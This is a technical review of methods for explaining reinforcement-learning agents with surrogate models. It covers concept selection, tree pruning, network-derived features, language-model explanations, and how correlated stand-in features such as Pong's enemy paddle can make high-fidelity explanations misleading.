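Raman and colleagues compared DRS with three simpler methods: random choice, a variance ranking that favours concepts true in about half of the states, and a method they call greedy. The greedy method scores each concept by how similar the action values are among states where it is true and among states where it is false. Despite its name, it scores each concept only once and then sorts the list, so both rankings ignore how concepts work in combination. The comparison did not include a simple stepwise search, which adds one concept at a time, choosing whichever separates the most remaining distance. Without the ordering and action constraints,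 such a search is guaranteed to separate at least 63% of the distance that the best set would, and it might do nearly as well as DRS.

Each method kept a quarter of the candidate concepts, and the researchers trained new policies on those concepts with six random seeds. The table gives the results with perfect detectors.

| Environment | Task | DRS against the best other method |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | balance a pole on a cart | 159% better |
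| MiniGrid | fetch a key and open a door | 28% better |
| Boxing | land punches on an opponent | 5% better |
| Glucose | dose insulin for a simulated patient | 44% better |
| Pong | return the ball | worse |

The large percentages depend partly on the reward scale. Raman and colleagues first rescaled every reward to run from 0 to 100, and for Glucose they set the ends of the scale at original rewards of −20 and 40 after seeing how the policies performed. On that scale, a rise in the original reward from 0 to 8.8 counts as a 44% improvement. If the scale had started at −40, the same rise would count as 22%. An appendix also reports a 131% gain for Glucose with ten concepts, which appears to be the same quarter of the list, and the paper does not explain the difference.

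CartPole has the largest gain, but the evidence for it is the weakest. The results are noisy, and Raman and colleagues note that small differences in the concepts or the training can greatly change a policy's performance. CartPole has only 12 candidates, so there are 220 ways to choose three. Training a policy on each set of three would have shown how close DRS came to the best choice.

The MiniGrid results show most clearly what DRS selects. On average, DRS kept three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, two of the eight about obstacles next to the agent, one of the ten about the key's position and one of the ten about the door's. The variance and greedy rankings kept none of the direction concepts, which matter because the right move depends on which way the agent is already facing.

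With noisy detectors, DRS and DRS-log matched the best possible score in MiniGrid, Pong and Boxing, and beat the other methods by at least 58% in CartPole. Oddly, DRS did badly in Pong with perfect detectors. Raman and colleagues suggest that its concepts make better use of uncertainty. Alternatively, the noisy detectors may pass on more information, because the policy receives their raw scores instead of a yes or no. For example, the raw score for "the ball is above the middle" may also indicate how far above it is. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) discusses this kind of leakage in models that classify birds. If it happened in Pong, the good result would be weak evidence about the concepts themselves.

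### The guarantee and the version that ran

Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the set of $k$ concepts with the smallest possible abstraction error. The proof depends on the ordering constraint, which makes the integer program process pairs in order of decreasing distance. They dropped that constraint in the experiments because it was too strict, so the guarantee does not apply to those results.

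A driving example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are eleven states: eight on dry road, two on wet road, and one on wet road with another car pulling out. Full throttle is worth 10 on dry road, 8 on wet road and 0 behind the other car, while braking is worth 7 everywhere. The surrogate is limited to one concept.

"A car is pulling out" groups the eight dry states with the two ordinary wet states, giving 16 pairs with a distance of 2 and a total of 32. "The road is wet" groups the dangerous state with the two ordinary wet states, giving two pairs with a distance of 8 and a total of 16. Without the ordering constraint, DRS therefore chooses "the road is wet", and its abstraction error is 8 instead of 2. The action constraint doesn't prevent this at $\rho = 0.75$, the value in the experiments, because wetness separates eight of the ten pairs of states that require different actions.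 With the ordering constraint, the 16 dry–wet pairs no longer count as separated, so the total for wetness rises to 48 and DRS chooses "a car is pulling out".

The bound on lost return still holds for whichever concepts DRS chooses, but their abstraction error may be larger than necessary. Under a second theorem, which also holds for these concepts, errors of up to $\delta$ in the estimated action values add at most $4\delta$ to the abstraction error.

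Raman and colleagues found that restoring the ordering constraint lowered the return in CartPole. This is plausible because the constraint prioritizes the most different pair of states, even if those states rarely occur, while return is an average that depends mostly on common states. The good results therefore came from a version without the guarantee.

### Why variance did as well on birds

Raman and colleagues compared DRS with human choices using 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 312 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. Most researchers use only 112 of these concepts, usually described as selected by hand. DRS chose the same 112, but so did ranking the concepts by variance.

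The way the 112 concepts were chosen probably explains this. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) used a majority vote to decide whether each concept applied to each species, then kept every concept that applied to at least 10 of the 200 species. This rule depends only on how common a concept is, not on whether it helps to identify a bird. A concept that is true in a share $p$ of the photographs has variance $p(1-p)$, which is small when the concept is rare, so ranking by variance drops the same concepts.

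DRS also behaves almost like a variance ranking on this dataset. For the birds, it sets the distance between two photographs to 1 if the species differ and 0 if they don't. With 200 equally common species, 99.5% of pairs differ, so DRS credits a single concept for nearly every pair that the concept separates. The number of those pairs is proportional to $p(1-p)$, like the variance. The agreement between the three sets is therefore poor evidence that DRS can replace expert judgement.

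Raman and colleagues also report that accuracy with 80 concepts was within 0.6% of accuracy with all 112. This suggests that some concepts are dispensable, but accuracy on this dataset is a doubtful measure of what concepts contribute. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the true concept labels of each photograph and identified the species in only 37.5% of cases, while published concept models exceed 70%. They warn against reading much into differences in accuracy, although some of this difference may come from noisy labels.

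### Adapting the method to an existing policy

DRS selects concepts for building a new agent. Raman and colleagues use a trained policy to estimate action values, then train a new policy on the chosen concepts and judge it by return. To explain the original policy, one would have to select concepts based on its actions, fit a surrogate to those actions, and score the surrogate by fidelity.

The four-state loop shows why action values are not enough. From states 2 and 4, moving left and moving right are worth the same. Suppose the target policy heads for state 1, so it goes left from state 2 and right from state 4. The distance between these states is 0, so DRS need not separate them, although a faithful surrogate must. The action constraint counts this pair, but the feature "even" separates four of the five pairs with different actions, enough to meet a 75% threshold. The resulting surrogate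 is wrong in one of the four states.

DRS can also keep concepts that the target ignores. For instance, it may use some of its limited number of concepts to distinguish two stretches of empty road that differ in value but need the same action. *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses another criterion with a similar problem. It looks for the smallest part of the state that is still Markov and still determines the reward, which is sensible for training an agent but could omit a variable that affects only the target's behavior.

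The version of DRS for birds is a better starting point. If the target's actions replace species, the distance between two states is 1 if the target acts differently in them and 0 otherwise. But a feature set that separates more pairs can produce a less faithful surrogate. Suppose the target brakes in 50 states and holds its speed in another 50. One feature set separates 40 of the braking states from all the holding states but merges the other 10 with them. This leaves 500 pairs unseparated, and the best surrogate matches the target in 90% of states. Another set divides the states into ten groups, each with five braking and five holding. DRS would rank this set higher because it leaves only 250 pairs unseparated, but no surrogate that uses it can match the target in more than 50% of states.

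Separating pairs of states does not guarantee a simple rule. Ten concepts whose values are assigned by coin flips would separate about 99.9% of all pairs, but a decision tree could use them only by memorising which combination of flips goes with which action.

Measuring fidelity directly may be better for a surrogate. Raman and colleagues need a substitute for return because testing a feature subset means training a policy for hours. Fitting a surrogate tree to recorded actions often takes seconds. Backward elimination on the 308 candidates from the traffic experiment would need at most about 47,600 fits, which is practical if each fit is fast.

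### Pruning as a way of selecting features

Pruning a tree also selects features, as in the traffic study by Bewley and colleagues. Each feature is evaluated in the context of the questions above it in the tree, so pruning can keep a question about a door that matters only after a question about a key. But it can only keep features that the greedy algorithm chose when it grew the tree.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared three ways of pruning decision trees on ten control tasks. They first converted trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. One method cuts each tree at a maximum depth. Another turns a node into a leaf once most of its cases share an action. The third, DACP, removes the nodes that the tree visits least often when it controls the agent, then measures the smaller tree's return. If the return falls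 too far, DACP splits the batch of removed nodes in half and tries removing each half separately, until it finds the nodes whose removal lowers the return.

This check is important because rarely visited nodes can be essential. A car may spend 2% of its time near junctions, so a method based only on visit counts would remove the junction rules early. DACP did best in most of the environments.

On a spacecraft-landing task, the average return fell from 236.5 for a tree with 1,024 leaves to 136.8 for one with 121, then rose to 206.4 for one with 32. Returns varied a lot between runs, so part of this pattern may be chance, but stopping at the first large drop would have missed a much smaller tree that performed better than the 121-leaf one.

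Ringer and Tokic measured tree size in leaves, so their results don't show how many features pruning removes. In CartPole, one pruning step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without lowering the return, but the smaller tree could still use all four numbers that describe the cart and pole.

DACP also uses return to decide what to prune, which suits building a readable agent. When the goal is to explain an existing policy, however, pruning by return can remove the behaviour that needs explaining, such as the car's pointless habit of slowing down for a vehicle close behind. On another version of the landing task, the tree already differed from the network it imitated before any pruning, scoring 233 when the network scored only 149. To keep the original policy's habits, DACP would have to check fidelity after each cut.

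### What the candidates leave out

A selection method can only choose concepts that are on the candidate list. In the four-state loop, neither concept distinguishes state 2 from state 4, so even keeping both would not produce a faithful surrogate for the policy that heads for state 1.

Raman and colleagues wrote their candidates by hand, mostly as thresholds on quantities such as the ball's speed. In *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the list from a description of a robot's task, a second model labels each camera image with the concepts that hold in it, and a decision tree uses those labels to choose the robot's next skill. A single image of the kitchen may not show what the robot has already done, so the method can also give the tree the concepts from the previous step. The researchers had to notice for themselves that a list of concepts about the current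 scene lacked this information.

DRS could reveal a gap in the candidate list, but the way Raman and colleagues run it can obscure the gap. Before optimising, they merge states that have the same answers to every candidate. If no candidate describes junctions, a state where the car brakes for a junction may be merged with one where it drives on, which removes the conflict between the two actions. If the remaining pairs still can't meet the action constraint, the procedure lowers $\rho$ by 0.05 at a time until it finds a solution. It therefore returns $k$ concepts whether or not the list was adequate. Counting the pairs of states that have different actions but the same answers to every candidate, before merging any states, would show how much the list leaves unexplained.

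## Features taken from the neural network itself

Features can be taken from inside the target policy, so that nobody has to think of them in advance. An agent that plays from images turns each screen into numbers, layer by layer, and computes its action from the last set. Suppose the surrogate reads those numbers too. If the policy does not act at random, two states with identical values must lead to the same action, so there is no aliasing and the fidelity ceiling is 100%. If a self-driving car responds to junctions, for example, the numbers must contain information about them, even if nobody thought to list junctions as a feature. But the numbers have no names, so somebody still has to work out what they mean.

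### Sixteen numbers and a tree

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, fit surrogates of this kind to agents that play the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. An image network compresses four consecutive frames into 16 numbers. The researchers record these numbers and the agent's action at every step over 1,000 episodes per trained agent, then fit a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to the data. This is ordinary behaviour cloning with network features as input.

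In one Ms. Pac-Man state, feature 13 is 6.81, feature 7 is 0 and feature 11 is 11.71. The tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, which it isn't. It then tests whether feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 at most 20.08. Both are, so the tree outputs action 7. In the recorded games, 76,141 states reached this leaf, and the agent took action 7 in 99.7% of them. But a reader can't tell from the rule whether Ms. Pac-Man was fleeing a ghost or heading for a pellet.

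Qian and colleagues also fitted surrogates to agents for LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. The simulator supplies eight physical quantities, so the surrogates don't need network features. An engineer can judge whether a path in the LunarLander tree is sensible. For example, one path fires the main engine when the vertical velocity is at most −0.1 and the rate of rotation is at most 0.02.

Any meaning people found for feature 13 would apply to only one network. The feature is that network's thirteenth output, and after retraining, that output may respond to something else.

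### Shapley values and SILVER

The name ReShap refers to Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the credit for a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features, and the result is the policy's output. Let $v(C)$ be the average output over states that share the current values of the features in a set $C$. With $n$ features in a set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

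$$\psi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big].$$

This is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features already known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known.

In the corridor with the door and the key, suppose the door is on the left and the agent has the key, so it goes left. The probability of going left is 0.5 if neither fact or only one is known, and 1 if both are known. Whichever fact is added second gets the whole increase of 0.5, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.25. A ranking by individual accuracy gives neither feature any credit. But Shapley values divide credit only among the listed features, so they cannot show that a feature is missing.

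SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, uses Shapley values to choose the states from which a surrogate learns. It computes the Shapley values of all features in each recorded state and sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions. It then finds the state closest to the boundary between each pair of clusters and fits a linear regression to these states. The method assumes that each cluster corresponds to one action, which can work with two actions but becomes unreliable with many.

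Qian and Zhao adapted SILVER to Atari games in October 2025 by recording the action the trained agent would take in each boundary state. This left them with very little data. The surrogate had one training state for each pair of actions, which meant 36 states for the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 actions in Road Runner.

ReShap, by the same two researchers and Guo, is the successor to that paper. It drops the boundary states and trains the surrogate on every state the agent visited. Shapley values therefore no longer influence the surrogate and only show which features matter most to the agent. In LunarLander, vertical velocity ranked first for all three learning algorithms, which makes sense for a landing task. In the Atari games, the ranked features are unnamed numbers.

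Even that ranking may be doubtful. For a deterministic policy, the formula in both papers averages the actions themselves. An average makes sense for a steering angle, but the moves in Ms. Pac-Man are numbered arbitrarily. Moves 2 and 8 average to move 5, which may be unrelated to either.

### How well the surrogates played

The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of its target's. PPO, DQN and A2C are the learning algorithms that trained the targets.

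| Task and target | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

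The table leaves out A2C on the two Atari games because those results are uninformative. In the recorded games, the Ms. Pac-Man agent always took action 8 and the Road Runner agent always took action 4. Any surrogate can copy a constant action, and the decision tree that does so is a single leaf.

Linear regression did badly because it predicts the action's number and rounds the result to the nearest integer, which again treats arbitrary labels as quantities.

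The trees' returns on the Atari games fit the expectation that network features contain what the agent needs. However, those returns come from the unpruned trees, while the trees printed in the paper stop after three questions to keep them readable. The paper gives no returns for the shorter trees, so it doesn't show that a tree small enough to read also plays well.

On LunarLander with DQN, the tree matched its target's action in 78.0% of states and logistic regression did so in 73.0%, yet logistic regression earned more than four times the tree's return. Expressing returns as percentages of the DQN agent's return may exaggerate this gap, because Qian and colleagues count that agent among their weaker ones. If the agent's average return were 20, the surrogates would have scored about 9 and 40, both far below the more than 200 that good agents earn.

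Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That ranking suits the goal of building a readable agent, but a surrogate whose return is twice this DQN agent's is a misleading explanation of it.

### What people learn from following a tree

Qian and colleagues also ran a study with 50 participants. Each participant saw Ms. Pac-Man states with a decision tree, worked out which action the tree would choose in four cases, and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The researchers timed each answer. They chart the results but don't state in the text what share of the answers was correct.

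The four questions do not seem to match the tree in the 2026 paper. They use values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, but the path described above uses features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds no higher than about 20. Qian and Zhao's 2025 tree uses features 2, 4 and 12, also with thresholds in the thousands. The participants probably worked with this older tree, which the researchers had fitted to only 36 states. The 2025 paper reports a study of the same design with 30 participants, all with some training in reinforcement learning.

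In the second question, feature 12 is 6,892.513, feature 4 is 765.015 and feature 2 is 6,187.522. The older tree compares these with thresholds of 14,173.283, 2,304.729 and 6,694.608. All three values are lower, so the answer is action 7, which someone could work out without knowing anything about Ms. Pac-Man.

Correct answers would therefore show that people can follow the tree, which is an advantage over a neural network, but not that they understand the agent. Someone looking at the screen can't see the value of feature 12, so they can't use the rule to predict the agent's next move or notice that the agent ignores ghosts. A better test would be to show people new screens and ask what the agent will do, or to give the agent a known fault and see whether people find it.

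Trust ratings don't fill this gap, because people may trust a tree for its tidy format. Qian and colleagues plan to use models that process both images and text to find meaningful features.

### Finding concepts first and testing them afterwards

Two other methods look for structures inside a network and then change them to see what effect they have. Their papers call these structures concepts, although at first no one can say what they mean.

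Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, works with agents that play Go on a 7×7 board. A network turns each position into 128 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts the positions into 64 groups. Pravetz then trains a new policy that receives only the group number. To test whether the groups matter, he assigned each of 500 positions to five wrong groups in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials.

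Pravetz takes this as evidence that the groups cause the agent's decisions. The groups were certain to cause the new policy's decisions, because the group number is the only information it uses apart from the rules about legal moves. The test doesn't show that the original network relied on the same distinctions.

A second test replaced the policy's moves in one group of positions at a time with random legal moves. Doing this for group 16, which covers 15.4% of positions, cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Doing it for the most common group, which covers 33.0% of positions, only cut the win rate to 90.6%. How often a feature occurs is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters.

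It is less clear that the groups represent Go strategy. For one agent, all the positions in its games fell into a single group, so the new policy treated them all alike, yet that policy won 98% of its games against the same Go program. The grouping also depends on the random starting point of the clustering. When Pravetz repeated the clustering from three starting points, the agreement between the groupings was 0.214, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. Another measure, at 0.587, suggests that the groupings share some structure. Anyone who named the groups might still have to rename many of them after rerunning the algorithm.

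Sorting states into groups can also bring aliasing back. Pravetz applied the method to the Atari game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to return a ball. The original PPO agent earned 15.1 points per life, and the policy based on 64 groups earned 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that frames in one group can require opposite moves, depending on how the ball is moving. The original agent played well using the full 512 numbers, so the grouping must have discarded information that those numbers contained.

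Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, build the concepts into the target policy itself. Their method, ELV, trains teams of agents to fight battles in the game StarCraft II. Each agent has 16 slots between its memory of the game and its choice of action. A slot has a probability $p$ that something is present, and its content is

$$c = p\,c^{+} + (1-p)\,c^{-},$$

where $c^+$ and $c^-$ are lists of 16 numbers for "present" and "absent". Nobody tells the network what each slot should represent.

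Sun and colleagues label the slots after training, using a network that reconstructs the agent's observation from the slots. They measure how strongly each slot affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as enemy 3 or a teammate. They then match each of the 11 parts to a different slot so that the total effect is as large as possible. This always produces 11 labels, even if some slots respond to several things at once, and a label can't name anything that isn't on the list of parts.

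Sun and colleagues then fixed one slot at a time at "absent" or "present" and had the team play ten battles with each setting. The unmodified team won every battle. When the slot for enemy 3 was fixed at "absent", the team won none, and when it was fixed at "present", the team won three. The team also lost all ten battles when the slot for the agent's own state was fixed at "absent". Fixing either of the two teammate slots made little difference, as the team still won eight or nine battles out of ten.

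With only ten battles per setting, the difference between nine wins and ten means little. A fall from ten to zero is clear evidence that the agents depend on a slot, but not that the slot represents enemy 3. Fixing a slot's value may also create combinations that never occurred in training, which could account for some of the lost wins.

One label has some direct support. Sun and colleagues followed the slot labelled "enemy 1" over a single battle. Its activation fell as that enemy moved away, rose when the enemy came close again, and dropped sharply when the enemy died. Other things also change when an enemy dies, so a stronger test would move or remove one enemy while keeping everything else the same.

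Even a correctly labeled slot can pass on much more than whether enemy 3 is present, because the lists $c^+$ and $c^-$ change with the agent's memory. A decision tree that used only the 16 probabilities could therefore still suffer from aliasing.

### Putting a surrogate into words

A language model can turn a path through a decision tree into ordinary sentences, but those sentences may not describe the agent. Kohler and colleagues objected that such an explanation may rest on information about the game from the language model's training.

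*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of this objection. Its method fits a decision tree to an agent with DAgger, extracts the path for one state, and converts it to text. A language model then writes the explanation from this text, a description of the task and a few examples.

In their main task, a medic and an engineer move through 20 rooms to rescue victims from under rubble. The researchers wrote the agents' policies themselves, so they knew the true reason for every action. "Rescue" agents clear rubble and help victims as soon as they find them, "Search" agents explore all the rooms first, and "Fixed" agents follow a set route and ignore everything else.

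Some moves fit both the Rescue and Search strategies. For 20 such moves by Search agents, GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly 90% of the time when given the tree path. Without the path, it was never correct, whether it was given examples of the agent's behaviour or only the current situation. It assumed that an agent in a rescue task must be trying to rescue people.

The same assumption led GPT-4 to name the strategy correctly in 70% of the ambiguous cases when the agents were following Rescue, even without any information about their behaviour. Researchers who tested only sensible agents could easily mistake this accuracy for insight into the policy.

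Even with the tree path, explanations of the ambiguous Search moves gave the right destination in only 35% of cases. A path lists the conditions that led to the current move, but those conditions may not determine which room the agent is heading for.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 29 people to predict an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were at least four times as high with explanations based on tree paths as with any of the three alternatives, which were no explanation, explanations based on examples of behaviour, and the path converted directly to text. This is better evidence of understanding than asking people to follow a tree, because they had to predict the agent's own actions.

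However, the participants did not significantly prefer the path-based explanations to the example-based ones, even though the path-based ones had helped them much more. They also could not reliably spot false statements. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but had still liked it at least as much. Preference and trust ratings are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true.

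The trees in these experiments used meaningful features. The rescue agents' states recorded the locations of known rubble and victims and which rooms the team had explored. For a version of Pac-Man, Zhang and colleagues wrote a state description that included whether there was a wall on each side of the player, information that OCAtari's object lists lack.

A language model has no basis for describing unnamed features in terms of the game. Qian and colleagues prompted the model for a reason in those terms, but its explanation for the Ms. Pac-Man state above only restated that feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. Nothing in the tree could have supported a more satisfying explanation, such as one that mentioned ghosts.

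A fluent explanation could even hide the fact that the surrogate lacks a feature. Suppose a surrogate for the self-driving car has only speed and the gap ahead as features, and its path for one moment ends in braking. A language model trained on text about how people drive might write that the car is slowing down for a junction. That may be true of the car, but the explanation can't have come from the surrogate, which has no feature for junctions.

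## When one feature stands in for another

Leaving out a feature that the target policy uses lowers a surrogate's fidelity only if no other input feature carries the same information. If another feature nearly always changes with the missing one, the surrogate can use it instead. The surrogate then matches the target's actions in almost every state but explains them by the wrong feature.

### The enemy's paddle in Pong

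In the Atari version of Pong, the agent controls the right paddle and the game controls the left one, called the enemy. Delfosse and colleagues trained a SCoBots agent on the game, turned its network into a decision tree, and traced the path through the tree for one state. The path depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, as if the agent were largely ignoring the ball, which a sensible player would watch.

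An agent can play this way because the enemy's paddle follows the ball, moving up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle every tenth frame. The correlation was 99.6%. If the heights were spread evenly over the 156 pixels that a paddle can cover, this would leave a typical mismatch of about 4 pixels, a quarter of the paddle's height.

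Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agent relied on the enemy rather than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. This explanation fits agents that play from the screen better than it fits SCoBots, which got their object positions from the game's memory.

The tree alone is weak evidence about the network, because the two features are so similar that a greedy algorithm could have used the enemy's height even if the network used the ball's. The researchers had to change the game to find out which one the network used.

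### Hiding the enemy and stopping it

In one altered version of Pong, the enemy plays as usual but is invisible. In ordinary Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, SCoBots averaged 17.2 points and networks that play from the screen averaged 16.4. With the enemy hidden, both kinds of agent fell to about −21, the level of random play.

Before this test, nothing had looked wrong with the screen-based networks. Delfosse and colleagues had drawn importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for a player that tracks the ball and aims past its opponent. They correctly showed that the enemy's paddle mattered, but an importance map doesn't show what the network computes from the parts it highlights.

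The collapse might instead have happened because a screen without a left paddle is unlike anything in the networks' training. A second version of the game avoids this problem by keeping all three objects visible. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced a set of altered Atari games, defines its "lazy enemy" as one that stays still after returning the ball until the player hits it back. The enemy's height therefore no longer shows where the ball is while the ball approaches the agent.

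Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran this test on many agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. The table gives average scores, leaving out the best and worst quarter of games. The names in the first six rows are learning algorithms, and the last two agents see a processed image of the objects without the background.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy |
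|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO, object masks | 18 | 12 |
| PPO, binary masks | 19 | 12 |

A lazy enemy should make the game easier, and people did score higher against one. Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people practise one of 15 games, play it for 15 minutes, and then play an altered version for another 15 minutes. Scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, including Pong. Everyone played the altered version last, so practice may explain part of the rise, but it is hard to argue that the networks failed because the game had become harder.

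Three of the agents kept winning when the enemy stopped moving. The PPO agent that saw the ordinary screen and the one that saw object masks both scored 18 in normal play, but only the first agent's score collapsed in this test. Two agents with the same score can therefore rely on different features, so a correct explanation of one may be wrong for the other.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested the problem in a custom version of Pong, although Delfosse and colleagues describe it as previously unknown. In the custom version, an agent struggled against an opponent that moved at random whenever the ball was heading away from it. The paper suggests that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball use that opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position.

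Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by removing the enemy from the list of objects and training new agents, which averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong and could also play with the enemy hidden. Rewarding an agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball also worked. So an agent can play well without knowing where the enemy is. But both fixes produce a new policy, and a surrogate that explains the old one still needs the enemy's height as a feature.

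### A surrogate that watches the ball

Suppose an analyst wants to explain the original agent and gives the surrogate only the positions of the ball and the agent's own paddle. Delfosse and colleagues did not fit such a surrogate, so what follows is an inference from their results.

The surrogate would probably learn to move up when the ball is above the paddle and down when it is below. The target follows the same rule but uses the enemy's paddle instead of the ball. The two disagree only when the agent's paddle is between the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle. If this happens in 3% of states, fidelity is 97%, and the analyst could easily blame the missing 3% on the size of the tree. The surrogate's return would also look good, but its explanation of the agent would be wrong and would hide the weakness that the altered games exposed.

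The true fidelity could be lower than 97%. The target moves to stay level with the enemy, so a gap of a few pixels between enemy and ball may often decide its action. The 99.6% correlation also comes from random play, and it may be weaker for a good agent, which wins points by hitting shots that the enemy can't follow. But the agent's moves matter little while those shots are flying away from it.

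In other cases the two features match perfectly. Delfosse and colleagues mention CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, and when researchers moved it, the trained agents still headed for the end. A surrogate that uses the distance to the coin would have the same fidelity on the training levels as one that uses the distance to the end.

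A policy can also depend on a feature that never varies in the ordinary game. When Blüml and colleagues coloured the paddle and ball red in Breakout, the score of the screen-based PPO agent fell from 391 to 4. A surrogate that uses only the positions of the paddle and ball might imitate this agent very well in the ordinary game, because the colours never change there. After the colour change, the surrogate would keep returning the ball when the agent no longer could.

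### Desired and prohibited features

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove in *How do I fool you?* that stand-in features can make an explanation misleading even when its fidelity is perfect. They study classifiers rather than agents, but fidelity means the same thing for both.

Lakkaraju and Bastani divide the features into three groups according to what users expect of a trustworthy model. Users want to see the desired features in it, object to the prohibited ones, and don't mind whether it includes the ambivalent ones. An explanation is acceptable if it includes the desired features and none of the prohibited ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that people trust a model when its explanation is acceptable and has high enough fidelity. An explanation is potentially misleading if it would lead people to trust a model they would reject if they saw its actual rules.

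An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still name the wrong feature. Suppose a desired feature $x_1$ always equals a prohibited feature $x_2$. The black box outputs 1 when $x_2 \ge 0$, and the explanation outputs 1 when $x_1 \ge 0$. They agree on every case that occurs, although the black box uses the prohibited feature and the explanation names the desired one.

A second theorem covers imperfect correlations. Let $L(f,g)$ be the share of cases in which two models disagree, and let $B$ be a black box that uses prohibited features. The theorem involves four other models and two quantities:

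- $E$ is the best readable explanation of $B$, whatever features it uses.
- $B_+$ is the acceptable black box that comes closest to $B$, and $\epsilon_R = L(B_+, B)$ is how often the two disagree.
- $E'$ is the best readable explanation of $B_+$, and $E_+$ is the best acceptable one. $\epsilon_A$ is the extra disagreement with $B_+$ that comes from using $E_+$ instead of $E'$.

Then

$$L(E_+, B) \le L(E,B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A.$$

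The proof uses the fact that if two models disagree on a case, any third model must disagree with at least one of them. So $E_+$ disagrees with $B$ at most $\epsilon_R$ more often than it disagrees with $B_+$. In turn, $E_+$ disagrees with $B_+$ at most $\epsilon_A$ more often than $E'$ does, and $E'$ disagrees with $B_+$ no more often than $E$ does. By the same fact, $E$ disagrees with $B_+$ at most $\epsilon_R$ more often than it disagrees with $B$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

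If $L(E,B)$ and $\epsilon_R$ are both 1% and $\epsilon_A$ is 0.5%, the acceptable explanation matches the black box in at least 96.5% of cases. Users satisfied with 95% agreement would trust a model they should reject. The important quantity is $\epsilon_R$, which is small when the other features can reconstruct the prohibited ones. In Pong, the desired feature would be the ball and the prohibited one would be the enemy's height, which the ball's height almost determines.

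### What law students trusted

Lakkaraju and Bastani used bail decisions to test whether people judge a model by the features in its explanation. In the United States, a judge decides whether a defendant goes free until the trial or waits in jail. The researchers had 37 features for about 32,000 defendants and asked 47 law students which features a model should and should not use. Every student ruled out race and gender. The two features students most often wanted a model to use were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

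The researchers then built a black box that used race and gender but neither of the two popular features. They made it from readable if-then rules so that they could show it to some participants as a baseline. They also fitted three explanations to it, each using a different list of features. Each of 41 students saw either the black box or one explanation and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

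| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The black box itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, so the percentages are rough. But the pattern is clear, and it fits the students' written reasons, which show that most of them based their decision on whether race and gender appeared. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently made little difference.

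Explanation 1 is the most relevant to choosing features. To make it attractive, Lakkaraju and Bastani only removed four features from the list. The fitting procedure then searched for readable rules with high fidelity, as it would for any surrogate. An honest analyst who left race and gender off the list could end up with the same rules. Explanation 1's fidelity was 1.6 percentage points lower than explanation 2's, a difference few people would notice.

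Six other students used an interactive version that let them ask how the model treats defendants of different races or genders, and only one of them trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense because the students could ask about features that an ordinary explanation might leave out, though they still had to know which features to ask about.

### Changing one variable and holding the rest fixed

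An experiment can separate two features that always change together in the recordings, as moving the junction would for the self-driving car. The analyst takes a recorded state, changes only the suspected variable, and checks what the target policy and the surrogate each do. For the Pong agent and a surrogate that uses the ball's position, there are four combinations to try. "Above" and "below" are relative to the agent's own paddle.

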